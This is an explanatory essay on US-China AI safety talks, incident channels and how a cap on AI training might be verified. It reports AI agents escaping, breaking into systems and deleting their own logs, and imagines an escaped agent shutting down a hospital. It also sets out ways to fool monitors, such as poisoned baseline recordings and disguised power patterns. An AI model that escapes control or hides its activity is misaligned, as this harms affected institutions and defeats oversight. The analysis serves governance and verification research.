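Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised talks on AI, which began in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and raised the danger of runaway AI. They said the Chinese officials treated this danger as an academic question and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips abroad, which the officials saw as an attempt to hold China back.

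Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two explanations. He said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap", and that they were also less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming. Better evidence might persuade an official who doubts the danger, but one who suspects a trap may distrust the evidence too.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The promise was easy to make, because neither government seems to have wanted AI to launch its missiles. The agreement didn't cover other weapons or limit AI development. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he says the administration didn't seem particularly interested.

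### From Mythos to the September summit

Anthropic's Mythos model changed that in the spring of 2026. Officials in both countries feared it could break into the computer systems of governments, banks and hospitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety.

Little happened over the summer. The two sides had planned to meet at least once before Xi's visit to Washington in September. A week before the visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought this "entirely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. But they met just in time. On 24 September, while Xi was in the United States, China's commerce ministry announced that negotiators had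 held the first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

The summit followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But its results on AI take up only three sentences in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The countries would establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

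The White House published almost the same text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. It added that both leaders had agreed to use this term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference in terms hardly matters, but a similar one over what counts as an incident could be serious.

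Neither text limits AI development, defines an incident or names the people who would staff the channel. Chinese officials involved in the negotiations said that they had had very little time and that the two sides would discuss specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published on Wallstreetcn.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

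Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. In the Chinese account, Xi called for a broader and vaguer aim, that both countries ensure AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

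In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then "major military actions". The second version would leave smaller attacks to machines. Even in a major operation, the human might be an officer with a few seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

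It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were under way, but as of 5 December neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had happened or been called off. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
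|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | To keep AI out of nuclear command and control | AI in other weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To begin talks on AI safety | When to meet and what to discuss |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | What an incident is, who staffs the channel, any limit on development |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To keep humans involved in major military actions, by Bessent's account | A written text, what "involved" means, any monitoring |

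### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI accident or attack. Its most important use would be to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents entered sensitive Chinese or American systems in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

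Suppose that an American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down the computers of a Chinese hospital. The governments haven't published a procedure, but suggestions that specialists made to the broadcaster VOA point to something like this:

1. The company reports the escape to the American government, under a law requiring it to do so.
2. Technical staff decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass a threshold agreed with China.
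3. They tell their Chinese counterparts that the agent escaped by accident, and explain which systems it may have entered and how to recognise it.
4. The Chinese staff compare this with what they can see on the hospital's network, and both sides work to shut the agent out.
5. If the agent has reached nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the staff quickly bring in the two countries' leaders.

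The first step could easily fail. OpenAI learned that its agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told it, and the agents had edited and deleted their activity logs. A Chinese hospital might likewise find the escaped agent before the American company knew it had escaped. The channel would therefore have to carry questions from the victim as well as warnings from the responsible country.

A government could also use the channel to disguise an attack. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the United States would report every accident but also pass off half its attacks as accidents, a report lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 33%. If the report had to include records that could be faked for only one attack in ten, the probability would fall to 9%. But such records might reveal how the company's models work. Paul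 Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The channel could even make silence more dangerous. Once each government expects a warning after every accident, an intrusion without a warning looks more like an attack, even though the company responsible may not have noticed the accident.

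Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't. Consequences for failing to report would make the reporting channel more like an enforceable agreement, but neither government's September statement mentions any.

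A working channel would reduce the danger of an accidental war without slowing the race. It might even speed the race up a little, because a rival that receives a full account of an accident also learns what the newest agents can do.

### Why each side distrusts the other

China objects to slowing down because it is behind the United States. If both countries froze development today, the United States would stay ahead. When the leading American companies call for a slowdown, they can therefore seem to be asking China to accept second place. During the September debate, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese diplomats also argue that American companies are responsible for the most dangerous advances, since China's public strategy is to spread AI through its economy.

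DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, leading Chinese experts again rejected the companies' appeals to slow AI. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake.

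Neither dismissed the danger. Gong wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, and the Chinese speakers generally favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. Xi had named loss of control as a risk in a July speech. In September China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that his warning matched private thinking inside Xi's government. Chinese officials in Geneva had doubted that the danger was real, but the disagreement is now more about whether slowing down is the right response.

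American officials doubt that China would keep an agreement or that anyone could check whether it had. Many in Washington also now think that earlier agreements, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a deal on hacking under President Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice.

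Copying adds to the suspicion. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (train cheaper models to imitate them), but it didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says people in Washington find it so hard to believe that China isn't pursuing AGI that they wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". A Chinese denial does little to reassure people who suspect this.

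China also has reason to be unsure of the American position. In September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and repeatedly rejected a slowdown because regulation might help China. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

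These doubts are a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown than to a channel for reporting incidents. A country that slows down alone may lose the race, but one that reports an accident and gets nothing in return loses only some secrecy. The channel therefore has low "exposure," Askell and colleagues' term for how much a party loses if it cooperates and the other doesn't.

### Chip controls during the talks

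On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent was leading the AI talks with China while his department drafted restrictions on it.

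Supporters of controls can argue that the controls lengthen the American lead, which Aschenbrenner wanted to use for extra safety work. A lack of computing power seems to be holding Chinese companies back, since Remler reports that some heads of leading Chinese laboratories say they may never catch up. In November, Bessent gave a different argument for an American lead, that it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

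But the rule doesn't require American companies to use a longer lead to improve safety. Controls also give China reasons to compete harder. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were many years behind, but if they succeed, the United States will be much less able to slow them down. A company that is short of chips also has more reason to copy an American model, and the White House says copying removes safeguards. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing says controls may also raise costs and fragment supply chains (Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026)).

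The effect of export controls on trust is easier to see. The controls dominated the discussion in Geneva because they looked like proof that the United States wanted to hold China back. In November, China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, which could include limits on the minerals that American industry needs.

Even so, the new rule didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting. In its account of the meeting, China didn't mention chips and promised more cooperation on AI. Xi said the two countries should manage the disagreements they couldn't yet resolve and keep them from escalating. This suggests that talks can continue after new controls, at least in the short run. That would be less certain if China turned out to have cancelled the November dialogue in response to the rule.

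It is harder to say whether controls make the race safer. They probably slow Chinese developers for now, but imposing a slowdown on China may make a mutual one harder to negotiate, because it confirms what Chinese officials already suspect about American motives.

### Alarm, a secure lead or personal contact?

Shared alarm best explains why the two governments began to make progress in 2026. They revived the idea of a channel soon after Mythos appeared, and agreed to set one up about two months after the Hugging Face incident, the kind of accident it would handle. In May, Sullivan said the Trump administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". But Trump was calling the danger a hoax days before the September summit, so officials' alarm may have mattered more than his. Alarm can also push a country to compete harder. Remler says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists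 "to the point of despair", and a government could respond by spending more on AI.

Bessent offered another explanation in May, saying he didn't think there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chan similarly thinks Trump is freer to approve discussions because he is confident in the American lead. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks stalled, and its lead in users' ratings was larger then than in March 2026, when it was 2.7%. Bessent also had a political reason to stress the lead, since it answers critics who think talking to China is a sign of weakness.

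America's lead may explain why its officials felt able to talk, but not why Chinese officials agreed. Chan thinks China has become more willing to talk as it has fallen behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Both could be right. A country in that position would want to hear about American accidents but would refuse to freeze the race while it was losing, which is roughly what China has done.

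Personal contact between leaders helps explain the timing of the first dialogue. Officials let the summer pass without one, then held it just before Xi arrived in Washington. Leaders like to have something to announce, and a summit gives their staff a deadline. But good relations between leaders aren't enough. Biden and Xi also met in person, and the talks they authorised in 2023 still went badly.

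Xi also has a practical reason to stay close to Trump. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further chip controls. China may therefore want AI talks partly to avoid those controls.

Trust that depends on two people is also fragile. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has about two years left in office. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing sees the new working groups and crisis channels as an attempt to make stability outlast his term. That would require officials to keep meeting when no summit is approaching, which they have not yet done publicly.

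## Whether an agreement to slow down could be verified

In September 2026 David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argued on Fox News that the United States could never check whether China was keeping a promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He thought the Cold War was different because the superpowers could check each other's nuclear promises. He also said that China would "race ahead" if America paused, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

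Sacks had sounded more confident about verification in 2025, while playing down the smuggling of American chips. He said in TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind* that AI chips sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so it was "very easy" to verify that they were where they should be. Both statements could be true, because inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. Verifying a slowdown agreement would require knowing both.

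Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than Sacks. Their *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the broadest survey of the methods, concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, as long as they let inspectors in. It also found that most of the technical methods needed years of development. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so they have a reason to hope that verification is possible.

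### A cap on training

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of cap greatly affects the inspectors' work.

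Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, it performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year. A cheat would therefore need about 80,000 H100s to exceed the cap of 10²⁷ operations within a year. The table gives the equivalent figures for lower caps.

| Cap (operations) | H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Power | How easy the site is to spot |
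|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 80 MW | Easy, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 MW | Just below the size at which satellites are reliable |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.8 MW | Its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.08 MW | It fits in a shipping container |

### Finding the data centres

Satellites can already find large data centres without anyone's permission. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a data centre drawing about 10 MW needs cooling towers or large water chillers to remove it. These look out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

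The research group Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites. It could trace many more chips, 15.7 million, to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number of chips unaccounted for to roughly a million. Anyone who could gather those chips in secret would have enough to break the 10²⁷ cap a dozen times in a year.

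Electricity records can narrow the search if power companies share them. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and the United States has at least 137 of them, some as large as 500 MW.

### Accounting for the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Existing technology is enough for this, provided inspectors are allowed to enter.

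Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones because few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

China is trying to become less dependent on those companies. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Alibaba is training its next models on chips of its own design. Inspectors would eventually have to enter Chinese chip factories. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so an agreement between two governments would need help from several other governments.

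Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think this method needs better security than chips had when they wrote.

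### Telling training from other work

The cap would let companies keep running finished models for customers, a process called inference, so inspectors would have to tell inference from training without relying only on the operator's word.

The most direct evidence comes from measuring the power chips draw. In training, a chip repeatedly runs the model, calculates how to improve it, and updates it, and the update draws power in a distinctive way. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of it doing different jobs. Their software could tell training, inference and other computing apart 97% of the time, even with AI models that were new to it.

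The researchers then tried to fool the software in four ways. Three barely worked once the software had learned from examples of other tricks. The fourth mixed small training updates into a stream of ordinary inference, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The tricks also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

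Chips have built-in sensors that could provide similar evidence without a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these sensors to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method was 98% accurate overall but caught only 43% of the best-disguised training. Its greater weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the sensors and could replay old readings while the chip did something else.

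Inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like and flag anything else, so that they don't have to predict every trick. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with a small model. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 80,000 chips would produce more than 200,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave inspectors with more than 200 false alarms to check each day.

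Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. The alarm threshold depends on recordings of permitted work, so an operator might secretly train a model while inspectors make those recordings. Adding 18 five-second recordings of training to 340 of permitted work was enough to hide training that ran alongside inference. The detector still recognised ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it only on that would think it was working. They would need to supervise the first recordings very closely.

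*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one power meter could monitor a whole data centre, which would avoid the expense and intrusion of putting a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate for a fraction of a second and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with false alarms 1% of the time.

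An operator could blur this rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the best-disguised training. In small trials, the disguise also increased the computing needed to get the same result by 93% to 267%. At that rate, an operator would need roughly 150,000 to 290,000 H100s to hide training that would otherwise take 80,000. However, the power readings were simulated, and other jobs with a regular rhythm can set off the alarm.

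Even a perfect detector would not show how much training had taken place. Every operation uses energy, so a data centre's electricity use puts an upper limit on the computation it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats how precise this limit can be as an open question.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text for customers but not the much larger exchanges needed for training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

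### Checking the records without seeing the secrets

An operator could keep a register of everything its chips had done, and inspectors could check whether there was enough unexplained chip time to break the cap. A lower cap would require them to account for more of the chip time. For example, a company with a million H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Inspectors would have to account for about 92% of its chip time under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, and more than 99.9% under a cap of 10²⁵.

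To check the register's accuracy, inspectors could rerun a small random sample of the recorded jobs. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the register contains.

The operator must not be able to rewrite its records once it knows which ones the inspectors have chosen. Inspectors can prevent this with hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints of data. Changing the data changes the code, but nobody can work out the data from the code alone. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would work like this:

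1. Everything that enters or leaves the data centre passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as unused fields and the exact timing of data packets.
3. It sends the inspectors a hash of the contents, but not the contents themselves. The operator gets a copy of the hash through a device that splits the light in the cable, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
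4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which runs the work again and reports whether it matches.

Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one yet.

The gateway design could let data leak out. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a large model in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same result each time would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some. The gateway also can't detect a hidden radio or cable, or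 stop secret work whose results stay inside the building.

The secure facility would be harder to build than the gateway. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how an AI company's customers could re-run recorded work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. But an intelligence agency trying to defeat these protections would have far more resources than a dishonest supplier. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state, and they called a data centre that both countries trusted "a tall order".

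They were more hopeful about fitting each chip with a separate secure processor that would monitor the chip's work and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in under two years. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed hardware enforcement among the tools that international proposals need but that don't yet exist at the necessary standard.

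| Task | Available now | Early tests | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find data centres | Satellites for sites above 10 MW; company and electricity records | None | Reliable ways to find small sites |
| Account for chips | Visits, counting and cameras | None | Chips that prove their location |
| Tell training from other work | None reliable against cheating | Probes on single chips; a building meter, in simulation | Slow connections between groups of chips |
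| Confirm the records | Registers kept by the operator | Re-running a model's recorded outputs | The gateway (a few months for a demonstration); a data centre both sides trust |
| Protect secrets | Protected processors, unproven against states | None | Secure processors beside each chip (under two years, by the 2024 estimate) |

Sacks is therefore right that the United States can't verify a cap from outside China today. But for a high cap, access may be a bigger obstacle than technology. If China let inspectors live at its largest data centres, they could verify a great deal by counting chips, reading meters and watching who came and went. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could ask the operator to switch them off.

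### Why testing models is a separate problem

A cap limits the inputs used to build a model, but governments might care more about what the model can do, such as whether it can design weapons or evade control. They might therefore prefer an agreement to test each other's models, which could go wrong in very different ways from a cap.

It is difficult to make sure that inspectors test the right model, because a government could hand over a weakened copy and keep the real one. Inspectors could expose this by comparing hashes of the tested model with hashes of the one in use, but only if they knew about every copy in use. Security is also difficult, because the owner doesn't want inspectors to steal the model and the inspectors don't want the owner to see the test questions in advance.

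Better hardware could solve both problems, but it would leave the hardest one, which is judging what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage. A chip count is either right or wrong, but if a model fails to design a weapon in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Embedded evaluators may have a better chance of telling which, but a rival's evaluators would also learn what the model was good at.

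### What people can reveal

A secret project needs people as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and give their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

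Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. A project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed within the year, while one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large projects, which satellites and chip counts are also most likely to detect. Whistleblowers may be rarer in China, where reporting a state project to foreigners would be extremely dangerous. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers could therefore worry American companies more than Chinese ones.

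Inspectors could also interview the researchers with the skills to advance frontier AI, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a similar right to question staff. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, payments for chip rentals, or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. These methods could help inspectors decide which buildings to visit, though they wouldn't measure a training run.

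### What could defeat a cap

Hidden facilities are the most obvious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried hard might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. One with 100,000 could break the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in a little over nine months. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, a government could cheat only with chips it had hidden before the agreement began, so the risk of a secret training run would be greatest at the start.

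Better algorithms would weaken the cap more gradually. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year. After four years, a developer would need only about 1,000 H100s to do what had taken 80,000. The cap would have to fall at the same rate to have the same effect, and it would soon cover sites too small for satellites to find.

The alternative is to restrict research into better algorithms, but compliance would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers would eventually need a larger cluster that is easier to detect. Scher speculates that banning this research would cut the effort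 going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

A developer could also spread training over many sites. Sixteen data centres with 5,000 H100s each have as much computing power as one with 80,000. An agreement that exempted small data centres would encourage this, so inspectors would have to monitor fairly small ones and add up the computing done at all of them. Slow connections between sites would make spreading out the training harder, unless researchers found ways to train with less communication. Scher suggests an agreement might have to prohibit that research too.

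AI systems that do research may be the biggest problem for verification. A cap on training would leave a country free to run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers, because inspectors would count that as inference rather than training. A project staffed mainly by AI would also have fewer people who might expose it. But governments could monitor AI researchers more closely than human ones without violating anybody's privacy. They could also use AI to check a company's code for forbidden work, if both sides trusted that AI.

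Faster research would leave less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the supply of computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up with the paused frontier, and the less time the other country would have to react after discovering it. In one example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for just under 19 months. A cap on training might therefore need to be combined with a limit on new chips or renegotiated regularly.

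### What inspections changed in nuclear arms control

The Cold War superpowers signed arms agreements that they could not fully verify. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I) of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers without inspections on each other's territory. Each relied on its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. This worked partly because the agreements limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines, rather than the warheads inside the missiles.

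On-site inspections later made more ambitious agreements possible. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and kept a permanent watch outside one of its factories. Under the START treaty of 1991, they could examine individual missiles to check how many warheads each carried, which no satellite could see.

Other agreements show the danger of accepting limits that can't be adequately verified. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Iraq worked on nuclear weapons in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider access to undeclared sites. Even strong inspection rights may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention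 allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member country, but no government has ever demanded one.

The closest AI equivalent of SALT I would be a cap so high that a country could break it only with a data centre visible from space. It wouldn't slow AI much at first, but it could get inspectors and governments used to working together before they tried something stricter. Unlike missile silos, however, AI chips have civilian uses, and a company could switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day.

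### Openness and security

Giving a rival enough access to reassure it can also help it catch up. An inspector who can see a company's code might learn how to train a better model, and a narrower lead can make a race more dangerous. A probe that detects forbidden training could also be very useful for espionage, even if it only takes electrical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design, recover its weights and reconstruct what users had typed.

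A government that wanted to sabotage its rival could also use a complete register of AI chips as a list of targets. The leading country has more technology to lose from inspections, but the country behind may be more afraid of revealing how far behind it is.

Inspectors can reduce these risks by collecting no more than they need. A building's power meter that takes a few readings a second reveals much less about a model than a probe that takes ten million a second. The probe could also take fewer readings, since Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with one reading in 256. Inspectors could also agree to receive only hashes, or only a yes-or-no answer.

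Some security measures make verification easier. If a company prevents anyone from copying a model out of its data centre, spies can't steal it and inspectors know where it is running. If copies have already spread to unknown computers, inspectors can't monitor them.

Neither country is likely to trust equipment that the other designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and American researchers, recommends looking for ways to develop verification tools that both countries can trust. Each side's experts could try to break the same gateway or power meter before anyone installed it in a real data centre.

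The United States could begin without China by testing verification tools on its own companies. In September, the Chinese state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that serious talks could start only after Washington had shown that its safety rules worked on American developers. A trial in an American data centre would help meet that demand and would expose faults in the equipment without giving Chinese inspectors any access.
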